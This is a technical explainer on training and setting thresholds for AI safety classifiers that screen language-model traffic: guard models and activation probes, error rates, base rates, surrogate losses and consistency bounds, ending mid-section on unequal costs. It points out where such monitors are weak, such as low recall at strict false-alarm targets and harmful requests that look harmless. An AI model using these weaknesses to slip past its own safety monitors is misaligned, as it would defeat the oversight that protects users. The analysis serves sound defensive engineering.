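# Training safety classifiers with surrogate losses and tuning their thresholds

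## How a safety classifier decides, and why the decision has no useful gradient

A safety classifier is a model that scores a user's prompt, a language model's reply or the whole exchange for harmfulness. The system around it can then refuse the request, cut off the answer or send the exchange to a closer check. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their language models because training the models to refuse has not held up well enough against determined users. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for the classifiers that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models.

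The classifier gives each text a score, and the system flags the text if the score is above a threshold and lets it pass if the score is below. Gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all neural networks, cannot train through this last step because the step has no useful gradient. Most developers therefore train the score with a smooth substitute for the count of errors and set the threshold afterwards. Others replace the step with a smooth curve and tune the score and threshold together.

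### From text to flag

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a separate language model. Public ones include Qwen3Guard, Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while producing an answer. Since the protected model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language-model classifier of similar accuracy. Developers can also ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. In the form that Kramár and colleagues used, this method returns a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

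Guard models and probes often work in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes suspicious texts to one that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascades that Anthropic built for its Claude models. In an early version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation at the second, so the first stage's threshold can be much lower than that of a classifier that refuses outright.

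A guard model or a probe outputs a logit z, which can be any real number. For the simplest probe, z is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the logit to a score between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability but may not be one. The system flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold t. The threshold can apply to either the logit or the sigmoid score, because the sigmoid preserves order. A threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid score is equivalent to 0 on the logit, and 0.1 is equivalent to about −2.2. From here on, t is a threshold on the logit unless stated otherwise.

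### Error rates, and what rarity does to them

Every decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Classifier flags the text | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Text is harmful | true positive | false negative |
| Text is harmless | false positive | true negative |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Some authors report the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus the TPR. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, links a high FPR to blocked safe content and annoyed users, and a high false-negative rate to unsafe content reaching users.

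Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The F1 score, a common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All these figures depend on the threshold t, sometimes heavily. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set for South-East Asian languages, varied the threshold on the squeezed score for three models. The F1 of two older guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose towards the usual 0.5. A classifier that ranks texts well can therefore score poorly at the default threshold.

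Precision also depends on how rare harmful exchanges are. If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of these roughly 1,090 flags, 90 are right, a precision of about 8%. With the same error rates, the classifier's precision would be 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges.

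*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that misbehave, does the same arithmetic on its own data, in which 8.1% of cases are bad. A detector with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% FPR has a precision of 0.60. Another, with 86% recall and a 78% FPR, has a precision of 0.089, so more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, and the first detector looks usable at that rate. At one bad case in 10,000, the rate in the example above, its precision would drop to about 0.002.

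For this reason, developers of deployed systems set thresholds according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial where flags had no effect on users. Its predecessor, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, which is about 19 additional refusals. Flagging 0.05% of a million exchanges still produces 500 flags, and if 100 of those exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the flags would be false.

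Public guard models can have much higher false-alarm rates on benchmarks. *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's report that compares its own guard models with public ones, gives a false-alarm rate of 6.8% for Llama Guard 4 and between 17.8% and 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. A vendor's comparison deserves some suspicion, and these figures aren't comparable to the 0.05% from live traffic, because benchmarks often include harmless texts that look harmful, unlike most live traffic. The gap suggests that a false-alarm rate means little without a description of the harmless texts used to measure it.

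### The ROC curve

A classifier with a fixed threshold has one operating point, the pair of its FPR and TPR. Lowering the threshold from above the highest score to below the lowest moves the operating point from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. This path is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical one. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counted as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ignores the text and 1 for a perfect ranking.

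The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or a base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to a system that must keep its FPR at 0.1%. The part of the ROC curve with an FPR of at most 0.1% covers a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Two classifiers can differ completely in that part and still have AUROCs that agree to two decimal places.

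### Gradient descent meets the step

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. A loss measures how bad those outputs are on a batch of labelled texts. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program computes the gradient with the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between a weight and the loss. If any of those derivatives is zero, the whole product is zero.

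Write the decision as d = step(z − t), where step(u) is 1 for positive u and 0 for negative u. Let ℓ be any loss that depends on the decision, such as the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. (To differentiate it, extend it to fractional d, for instance as 1 − d for a harmful text and d for a harmless one.) For a weight w inside the classifier, and for the threshold, the chain rule gives

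∂ℓ/∂w = ∂ℓ/∂d · step′(z − t) · ∂z/∂w

∂ℓ/∂t = −∂ℓ/∂d · step′(z − t)

Both contain the factor step′(z − t). The step is constant on either side of its jump, so this factor is 0 wherever z differs from t, and it does not exist at z = t. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, give this as the reason the step is hard to use inside a network trained by backpropagation, and offer the logistic sigmoid as a differentiable approximation. Pellegrini and Masquelier (2021), in *Fast Threshold Optimization for Multi-Label Audio Tagging Using Surrogate Gradient Learning*, encountered the same zero derivative when they set out to tune the thresholds of sound classifiers.

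The step provides no useful gradient, even though networks train with many other functions that lack a derivative somewhere. The most popular of these is the ReLU, which returns the larger of u and 0 and has a kink at 0. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) records the usual defence that such points are too rare to cause trouble. This is plausible for the ReLU, since the slope on each side of the kink (0 or 1) describes how the function behaves there. The defence fails for the step because the function changes only at the rare point, and the slope of 0 on either side gives no information about that change.

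For example, suppose three harmless texts have logits −1.0, 0.2 and 1.4, and two harmful texts have logits 0.8 and 2.5.

| Threshold t | Wrong decisions out of 5 |
|---|---|
| below −1.0 | 3 |
| −1.0 to 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1.4 | 2 |
| 1.4 to 2.5 | 1 |
| above 2.5 | 2 |

As t varies, the error stays constant except for a jump at each text's score. At t = 1.0 two decisions are wrong, and moving t to 0.7 or 1.5 would correct one of them. But the derivative is 0 at 1.0 and also at 0.7 and 1.5, the best thresholds available. Because the derivative is the same at good and bad thresholds, gradient descent leaves t wherever it starts. The network's weights have the same problem. A small change to them that raises the harmful text's score from 0.8 to 0.9 moves it in the right direction, but with t at 1.0 no decision changes, so the error stays the same.

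### The gradient that averaging loses

The error has no gradient on any finite set of texts, but it does have one over the population from which they come. Most accounts leave out this distinction, which matters for what follows.

With more texts, the flat stretches become shorter and the jumps smaller. For a million texts, a plot of the error looks like a smooth valley, but up close it still consists of flat stretches and jumps. The valley has a slope, and its steepness at t depends on how many harmful and harmless texts have scores near t, because those are the texts whose decisions change when t moves.

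To make this exact, let p be the share of harmful texts, f₁ the probability density of their scores and f₀ the density of the harmless scores. Let C₁ be the cost of missing a harmful text and C₀ the cost of flagging a harmless one. The expected cost per text at threshold t is

E(t) = C₁ · p · (1 − TPR(t)) + C₀ · (1 − p) · FPR(t)

and its derivative is

dE/dt = C₁ · p · f₁(t) − C₀ · (1 − p) · f₀(t)

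Raising the threshold t slightly lets through the harmful texts that score right at t (the first term) and stops wrongly blocking the harmless texts that score there (the second term). This derivative is generally not 0. But averaging the derivatives for each text in a sample gives exactly 0, however large the sample, because when scores are continuous, the probability that a text scores exactly t is 0.

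The error comes from treating the derivative of an average as the average of the derivatives. The two are equal only if the function is regular enough, and a function with jumps is not. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, points out that the standard method of differentiating through each sample relies on this equality and so cannot handle discontinuous costs. The problem is familiar to people who train robots in simulation, where a ball that hits or misses a wall produces the same kind of jump. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proves that the averaged sample gradients almost surely fail to converge to the right value when the function jumps. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022), Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues use the bare step as their example. When they add Gaussian noise to its input,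 the expectation is a smooth S-shaped curve with a positive slope everywhere, but the averaged sample gradients are 0 everywhere. They note that the spread among the samples is also 0, so the usual warning sign of a bad estimate is missing.

An example with actual distributions shows what the lost gradient is worth. Let harmless logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful ones a normal distribution with mean 2 and the same spread. At the best threshold dE/dt is 0, which means that f₁(t)/f₀(t) = r, where

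r = C₀(1 − p) / (C₁p)

is the ratio of harmless to harmful texts, weighted by the cost of each error. For these two bell curves the left side works out as e^(2t − 2), and so

t = 1 + 0.5 ln(r)

The left side grows with t, so the weighted error falls up to this point and rises after it, which makes the point a minimum. In the earlier example, with 9,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, r is about 100 if one missed harmful exchange counts as much as 100 false flags. The best threshold is then about 3.3.

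| r | Best t | TPR | FPR | Cost, as a share of the cost of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 72% |
| 100 | 3.30 | 9.6% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 99.7% |

The AUROC of this classifier is 0.92 in every row. At r = 1 it removes two thirds of the cost, but at r = 100, even with the best threshold, it catches fewer than one in ten harmful texts and is barely worth running. Only a score that separates the two groups better would help. Real scores seldom follow such neat curves, but the condition for the best threshold, f₁(t)/f₀(t) = r, still applies to them.

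The weights of the network have a population gradient too. Fries (2018), in *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)*, derived the general rule for use in finance, where an option that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above some level has the same jump. The derivative of an expected step is a product of two things: the density of the scores at the threshold, and the average, over the cases that lie exactly at the threshold, of the derivative that the chain rule would have given without the step. For a classifier with weight w, this gives

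∂E/∂w = C₀(1 − p) · f₀(t) · avg₀(∂z/∂w) − C₁p · f₁(t) · avg₁(∂z/∂w)

where avg₀ and avg₁ are averages over the harmless and the harmful texts with z = t. The direction in which the weights ought to move thus depends entirely on borderline texts. A harmful text that scores far below the threshold contributes nothing, badly misjudged as it is, because no small change to the weights will rescue it.

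### Four ways to get a gradient back

The most direct remedy is a finite difference, which moves the threshold by an amount h, counts the errors again and divides the change in errors by h. The count includes every text that the threshold passed, so the estimate accounts for the densities. But h is hard to choose. In the five-text example, starting from t = 1.0, a shift of 0.05 crosses no text and gives 0, while a shift of 0.5 gives a slope of −0.4 if the threshold moves up and +0.4 if it moves down. Fries makes the general point that small shifts give very noisy estimates and large shifts give biased ones.

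Smoothing the step is more common in machine learning. The usual method is to replace step(z − t) with a sigmoid σ(a(z − t)), whose slope a sets how sharp it is, and differentiate the sigmoid. The derivative is a bump centred on t, about 1/a wide, with an area of 1. Averaging the bump over the harmless texts counts those near t, giving more weight to the nearer ones, and so estimates f₀(t). The same average over the harmful texts estimates f₁(t). Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate. The smooth curve therefore recovers estimates of the two densities that were missing from the per-text derivatives. Fries shows that if the curve is a straight ramp of width w instead of a sigmoid, the smoothed derivative equals a finite difference taken case by case. The same trade-off between noise and bias then applies, with w in place of h.

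The trade-off is severe for a safety classifier because few texts score near the threshold. In the two-Gaussian example with r = 100, a sample of 10,000 harmless texts and 100 harmful ones has, on average, fewer than two texts of each kind in a band of width 0.1 around the best threshold. With a bump that narrow, the gradient depends on only three or four texts. A much wider bump includes harmless texts with lower scores, where the density is many times higher.

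Suh and colleagues explain why a steep smoothed step can mislead even though it has a proper derivative everywhere. They use the example of a random number that is nearly always 0 but equals 1/β with a small probability β. Its mean is 1, but most samples of moderate size contain only zeros. The estimated mean is then 0, and the estimate looks very reliable because all the values agree. The gradient of a steep sigmoid behaves similarly, since almost every text contributes next to nothing and a rare borderline text contributes a great deal. Fries's remedy is to estimate the two factors separately, using a wide band for the density and a narrow one for the average over borderline cases. This greatly reduced the noise in his tests on a simulated option. The method is appealing for classifiers because it is the density estimate that suffers when texts are scarce.

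A third approach perturbs the threshold t at random and uses only the resulting errors. It draws a noise value v from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, measures how far the error at t + v exceeds the error at t, multiplies the difference by v/s², and averages over many draws. This doesn't require the derivative of the step. Suh and colleagues show that estimates of this type remain unbiased when the function jumps, though their variance is often high. They are unbiased estimates of the gradient of the noise-blurred error, so a large s changes the target, much as a wide bump does. Adding the noise and then differentiating each sample still gives zero, as in Suh and colleagues' first example.

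The last and by far the most common method replaces the error count during training with a surrogate loss, which has a useful gradient. Surrogate losses are easiest to define using the margin, which is the logit multiplied by +1 for a harmful text and by −1 for a harmless one. The margin is positive when the decision at logit 0 is right, so the zero-one loss is 0 for a positive margin and 1 for a negative one. Zhang's lecture notes, *Convex Relexation of ERM*, define a convex surrogate as a convex function of the margin that never rises as the margin grows and never falls below the zero-one loss. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes with cross-entropy, which belongs to this family up to a constant factor. They chose the threshold only after training, on separate validation data, by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives that gave the most weight to false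 positives on ordinary harmless traffic.

A surrogate gives every text some influence on the weights, including badly misclassified texts that the population gradient ignores. This makes training stable, but it also means the weights that minimise the surrogate may not minimise the errors.

### The computational cost of exact minimisation

There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm, with or without gradients, can find the weights with the fewest errors for linear classifiers, which include the simplest probes. Finding the linear classifier, or halfspace, that agrees with the most labelled examples is the same task as the Hemisphere problem, which theorists proved NP-complete decades ago. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data, and most experts believe that none exists.

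Approximation does not help in the worst case. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) review the earlier results in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. The first ruled out coming within a factor of 261/262 of the best achievable accuracy, later ones ruled out 84/85, and then two groups independently ruled out any constant factor above 1/2. Their own theorem is stronger. Suppose a rule as simple as "feature 3 is present and feature 8 is absent" labels all but a small fraction ε of the examples correctly. Such a rule is itself a halfspace, so a nearly perfect linear classifier exists. Yet finding any halfspace that labels more than a fraction 1/2 + ε correctly is NP-hard, for every constant ε above 0. A classifier that gives every text the more common label already gets at least half of them right.

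The theorem applies only to algorithms that must return a halfspace, and *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness result covers algorithms free to return another kind of classifier. The evidence that learning is hard for those algorithms rests on other assumptions. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (2010), for instance, derives hardness for any learning algorithm, provided that a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as people think. These results all concern the worst case, in which the exceptions are placed where they make learning most difficult. Feldman and colleagues point out that halfspaces are easy to learn when one of them fits the data perfectly, and that efficient methods also exist when the wrong labels occur purely at random. The good results of ordinary probes suggest that language model activations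 mostly do not resemble the hard instances, though this is an empirical question.

Smoothing the step does not remove the worst-case difficulty. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) cites a result for a straight ramp in place of the step. Under a cryptographic assumption, no algorithm can minimise the resulting loss, even approximately, in time polynomial in the ramp's steepness. The problem is manageable when the ramp is gentle, but not when it is steep enough to approximate the step closely. Convex surrogates make the problem computationally tractable, but the same paper notes that the halfspaces they produce are not necessarily optimal.

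This hardness comes from choosing the weights that produce the scores. Once the scores are fixed, the best threshold is easy to find, because n texts allow at most n + 1 different outcomes, as in the six rows of the five-text table. A program can sort the scores, try one threshold for each outcome and return the best one for the sample in a fraction of a second, without a gradient.

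## Choosing a loss to train the score

Since the threshold is the easy part, most of the work lies in training scores that separate harmful texts from harmless ones. The surrogate loss determines how much each training text influences those scores. Write m for the margin, which is z for a harmful text and −z for a harmless one, and φ(m) for the loss. For a weight w in the network, the chain rule gives

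∂φ/∂w = φ′(m) · (±1) · ∂z/∂w

with a plus sign for harmful texts and a minus sign for harmless ones. The last factor depends only on the network. The loss enters through φ′(m), its slope at the text's current margin, so comparing losses mostly means comparing slopes.

### Six losses and their slopes

| Loss | φ(m) | φ′(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | −σ(−m) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 for m < 1, 0 for m > 1 |
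| Exponential | e^(−m) | −e^(−m) |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | −2(1 − m) |
| Focal, with exponent g and q = σ(m) | −(1 − q)^g · ln q | −(1 − q)^g · (1 − q − g·q·ln q) |
| Sigmoid | σ(−m) | −σ(m)·σ(−m) |

Logistic loss and cross-entropy are the same here. Cross-entropy is −ln σ(z) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − σ(z)) for a harmless one, and both expressions equal ln(1 + e^(−m)). The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine and the exponential loss from AdaBoost, two older methods of training classifiers.

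The exponential loss is the most sensitive to bad mistakes. Its slope is about −403 at a margin of −6, so one such text influences training as much as about 403 texts at margin 0. The squared loss penalizes even texts that the classifier gets comfortably right. Its slope is positive above a margin of 1, so training lowers the margins of those texts. The loss at a margin of 5 is 16, the same as at a margin of −3.

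The focal loss, which came from object detection, reduces the influence of easy texts. With g = 0 it is the logistic loss. A common choice is g = 2, which gives a slope of −0.005 at a margin of 2, about a 24th of the logistic slope. At a margin of −2 the slope is −1.08, slightly steeper than the logistic one. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 harmless texts at margin 2 and 100 harmful texts at margin −2. Under the logistic loss, the total slope of the easy harmless texts is more than 13 times that of the misjudged harmful ones, whereas under the focal loss the harmful texts' total is about twice that of the harmless ones. The focal loss's advantage is partly temporary, because the logistic slope of the easy texts also shrinks as training raises their margins.

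### Badly misjudged texts

The largest practical difference is in how the losses treat texts on which the classifier is confidently wrong.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | Hinge loss | Hinge slope | Sigmoid loss | Sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.00 | −0.998 | 7 | −1 | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| −2 | 2.13 | −0.881 | 3 | −1 | 0.881 | −0.105 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.500 | 1 | −1 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
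| 2 | 0.13 | −0.119 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −0.105 |

The sigmoid loss is a smoothed step with a = 1 and t = 0, so borderline texts have most of the influence on it, as they do on the error count. At a margin of −6, the slope of the logistic loss is about 400 times that of the sigmoid loss.

Whether this is good depends on why the text has such a low margin. The label may be wrong. If an annotator marked a recipe for lentil soup as harmful and the classifier gives it a logit of −6, the classifier is right, but the logistic loss still trains it at nearly full strength to raise the score. The label may also be right, as when a harmful request looks harmless and gets the same logit of −6. The sigmoid loss then does almost nothing to correct the classifier's error. Because both texts have the same margin, no loss that depends on the margin alone can treat them differently.

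For labels that are wrong purely at random, the effect can be worked out exactly. Suppose annotators flip each label with probability δ, whatever the text. The sigmoid losses at m and −m always add up to 1, so the expected loss becomes

(1 − δ)φ(m) + δφ(−m) = δ + (1 − 2δ)φ(m)

This is the original loss, scaled down and shifted by a constant. As long as δ is below one half, the same weights minimise both losses for any kind of network. The logistic loss satisfies φ(−m) = φ(m) + m, so its expected value becomes φ(m) + δm. The extra term penalises large margins. With 3% of labels flipped, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.97/0.03), about 3.5, and training pushes scores beyond that point back towards 0. A flexible network can limit every text's score to that level and still make the same decisions. A linear classifier can't adjust each text's score separately, so the extra term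 can move its boundary between harmful and harmless texts.

Real annotation errors cluster on ambiguous texts, so the sigmoid loss rarely gets the full benefit of this result. Its weakness on hard cases is also more serious for a safety classifier than for most others, because harmful requests that look harmless are the ones developers most need to catch. When the data set is small enough, training with the logistic loss and having people recheck the texts with the highest losses seems the better compromise.

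### When a low surrogate loss means few errors

A surrogate is worth minimising only if a low value also means few errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this holds. Consider all the texts that look identical to the classifier, and let η be the share of them that are harmful. They all receive the same logit z, and their average loss is

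C(z) = ηφ(z) + (1 − η)φ(−z)

Flagging them if η is above 1/2 and letting them pass if it is below gives the fewest errors. A loss is consistent if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest C(z) with z at 0 or on the wrong side of it is strictly higher than the lowest C(z) overall. Minimising the loss then always puts z on the right side of 0.

For the exponential loss with η = 0.3, the average loss 0.3e^(−z) + 0.7e^z is lowest at z = ½ ln(3/7), about −0.42, where it equals 0.92. Flagging these texts would require a positive z, but the average loss for z ≥ 0 is at least 1, its value at z = 0. Since 1 is greater than 0.92, the loss passes at this η, and the same calculation works for every other η except 1/2.

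Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at margin 0 and its derivative there is negative. The slope of C at z = 0, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0), shows why this condition is sufficient. If η is above 1/2 and φ′(0) is negative, C is falling at 0. Because C is convex, it is then higher at every negative z than at 0, so a score with the wrong sign cannot minimize it. The same argument with the signs reversed covers η below 1/2.

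The logistic, hinge, exponential and squared losses all pass, with slopes at 0 of −0.5, −1, −1 and −2. The hinge loss has a kink, but it is at margin 1, where it does no harm. The loss of the old perceptron algorithm, max(0, −m), fails because its kink is at 0. A classifier can reach the minimum loss of 0 by giving every text a logit of 0, which does nothing to separate safe texts from unsafe ones.

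The focal and sigmoid losses are also consistent, but they aren't convex, so the check doesn't apply to them. Zhang's notes give a theorem that covers the focal loss without requiring convexity. If a loss has a nonzero slope at 0 and is lower at every positive margin than at its negative counterpart, the theorem guarantees that any logit with the lowest average loss is on the correct side of 0. For the sigmoid loss, C(z) is η + (1 − 2η)σ(z), which falls steadily as z moves towards the correct side.

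Training stops before it reaches the minimum, so a developer also needs to know how many errors a nearly minimal loss allows. Call the error rate above the lowest possible one the excess error, and define the excess loss in the same way. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

where the function ψ depends on the loss. For a convex consistent loss, ψ(u) is φ(0) minus the lowest value of C when η = (1 + u)/2. This gives u for the hinge loss, u² for the squared loss and 1 − √(1 − u²) for the exponential loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows at most 1 percentage point of excess error with the hinge loss, but up to 10 points with the squared loss and 14 with the exponential loss.

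The gap between hinge and the other losses follows a general pattern. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that for smooth convex losses with a negative slope and positive curvature at 0, the bound on excess error shrinks as the square root of the excess loss. For losses made of straight pieces, such as hinge, the bound shrinks in proportion to the excess loss.

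The square root matters mainly when many texts are close to 50/50, so this argument for the hinge loss is weaker than it looks. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), gives a sharper bound for data without such texts. If every kind of text is either at least 90% harmful or at least 90% harmless, an excess logistic loss of 0.01 (using base-2 logarithms) allows about 1.5 percentage points of excess error, compared with 12 under the general bound. A labelling policy that resolves ambiguous cases can therefore improve the guarantee more than switching from logistic to hinge loss.

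### Which losses yield probabilities

Consistency concerns only the sign of the score, which corresponds to a decision at η = 1/2. Safety classifiers usually operate far from that point, so it also matters which η other scores correspond to. Minimising C(z) gives the ideal logit for each η.

| Loss | Ideal logit at η = 0.6 | Ideal logit at η = 0.9 | How to recover η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | σ(z) |
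| Exponential | 0.20 | 1.10 | σ(2z) |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.80 | (1 + z)/2 |
| Focal, g = 2 | 0.15 | 0.82 | longer formula |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Sigmoid | +∞ | +∞ | impossible |

For the logistic loss, the ideal logit is ln(η/(1 − η)), which the sigmoid converts back to η. The focal loss gives scores that are too close to 0.5. For example, texts that are harmful 90% of the time have an ideal logit of 0.82, which gives a score of 0.69. The scores still rank the texts correctly, and a developer can correct their values afterwards.

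The ideal logit under the hinge loss is +1 for any η above 1/2 and −1 for any η below, so a perfectly trained hinge classifier gives the same score to texts with a 60% chance of being harmful and texts with a 99% chance. No threshold can flag the second group without also flagging the first. Real hinge-trained scores vary because no network reaches the ideal, but the loss doesn't train those differences to track η. For a developer who will choose the threshold later, perhaps several times, this is a stronger reason to prefer the logistic loss than any of the error bounds is to prefer the hinge loss.

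Even with the logistic loss, the scores are guaranteed to be true probabilities only if training reaches the loss's minimum, the network is flexible enough, and the data is unlimited. So a trained network's scores still need to be checked.

### Linear probes and other restricted models

The consistency theorems depend on the same two conditions, unlimited data and a flexible enough set of classifiers. The second is easier to overlook. As Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) point out, the results assume that the set contains the best possible classifier. A large fine-tuned guard model may come close to meeting this condition, but a linear probe often won't, since it can only take a weighted sum of activations.

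*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows how much can go wrong when a classifier is trained with a convex surrogate loss, using an example with a single feature x and a linear score z = wx + b. Most texts, a share of 1 − ν, lie close to 0, with half of them harmful at x = M and half harmless at x = −M. The remaining share ν lies far out with the labels reversed, harmful at x = −1 and harmless at x = +1. With b = 0 and any positive w, the score misclassifies only the share ν.

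By symmetry, a convex loss is lowest at b = 0, where its average is

(1 − ν)φ(wM) + νφ(−w)

The slope of this average at w = 0 is φ′(0) · ((1 − ν)M − ν). For a consistent convex loss φ′(0) is negative, so if M is less than ν/(1 − ν), the slope is positive and the loss is lowest at a negative w, which misclassifies every text near the centre. With ν = 2% and M = 0.01, the classifier that minimises the loss has an error rate of 98%, although another linear classifier has an error rate of 2%. The distant texts determine the sign of w because a change in w moves their scores a hundred times as far as those of the texts near the centre. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for any convex loss, and for any positive error rate of the best linear classifier, the linear classifier that minimises the loss can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

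The sigmoid loss is lowest in the right place here, at a very large positive w, but gradient descent may not get there. With the same numbers, the loss has a hump at w ≈ 1.8 and a local minimum at w ≈ −1.8. From w = 0, or any other w below the hump, small gradient steps lead to the local minimum and the same 98% of errors. The convex loss is easy to minimise, but its minimum is in the wrong place.

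The guarantees improve when some linear classifier is accurate and leaves room around its boundary. Here the inputs are scaled to length at most 1, the weight vector is limited to length B, and ν is now the share of texts on which the best such classifier has a margin below 1. Ben-David and colleagues prove that minimising the hinge loss gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. They also prove that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half that bound, with this lower limit capped at 50%. The worst-case guarantee for hinge is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best possible for any convex loss.

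With B = 20 and ν = 0.1%, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 2.1%. For the same B and ν, the exponential loss can produce an error rate of at least 12.5% on some data, because its worst case grows exponentially with B. The worst case of the squared hinge loss grows with the square of B. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows only linearly for large B, much like that for the hinge loss, so the theory gives little reason to give up the probabilities that the logistic loss provides.

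These results cover every possible distribution, including contrived worst cases, so they don't predict the error rate of an ordinary probe. They do show that a small group of texts with unusually large activations and labels that contradict the rest is a risk worth checking for. Looking at the texts that contribute most to the gradient is a quick way to find such a group.

#### Bounds for a fixed set of classifiers

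H-consistency bounds, the main subject of Zhong's thesis, address the flexibility problem directly. H stands for the set of classifiers that the developer actually searches, such as linear probes with bounded weights. The bounds compare a classifier with the best one in H, and they hold for any classifier in H, including one that training has not fully optimised. In their general form,

excess error within H ≤ Γ(excess loss within H + gap of the loss) − gap of the error

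where Γ is an increasing function that depends on the loss and on H. The gaps, which Zhong calls minimizability gaps, measure what H loses by being restricted. Each is the lowest average that a single classifier in H can reach, minus the average that would result from choosing the best classifier in H separately for each text.

The example of Ben-David and colleagues shows how the gap affects the bound. For the hinge loss and linear classifiers whose constant b can reach 1, Γ leaves its input unchanged. With ν = 2% and M = 0.01, the lowest hinge loss is 0.9898, at w = −1. The classifier found by training has this loss, so its excess loss is 0. Choosing a separate classifier for each text would bring the loss to 0, so the gap of the loss is 0.9898, and by the same reasoning the gap of the error is 0.02. The excess error is therefore at most about 0.97. The true excess error is 0.96, so the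 bound is nearly exact, but it is too large to give any assurance that the classifier is accurate.

This is an extreme case, but it shows that the difficulty has moved into the gap. Older theorems assume that the gap is 0, while H-consistency bounds include it as an explicit term. Zhong describes it as a property of H and the data that nobody can hope to estimate. The bounds add a way to compare losses for a given H. For example, with a sigmoid loss written as 1 − tanh(km), the bound on linear classifiers contains a factor of 1/tanh(kB), where B now limits the constant b. With k = 1, this factor is 2.2 for B = 0.5 and 1.005 for B = 3, so a tighter limit on b weakens the guarantee.

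Any developer can compute a much simpler bound on the error rate from the average loss. The hinge loss and the logistic loss in bits are never below the zero-one loss, so the average of either over a set of texts is at least the error rate on those texts at logit 0. On harmless texts, the error rate is the FPR, so an average logistic loss of 0.02 bits on fresh harmless texts means an FPR of at most 2%. For a target FPR of 0.1%, counting false positives directly is far more informative.

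### Unequal costs and class weights

The consistency results above count a missed harmful text the same as a false flag. With the costs C₁ for a miss and C₀ for a false flag, as before, flagging is the cheaper decision when ηC₁ exceeds (1 − η)C₀, which means when η is above

α = C₀/(C₀ + C₁)

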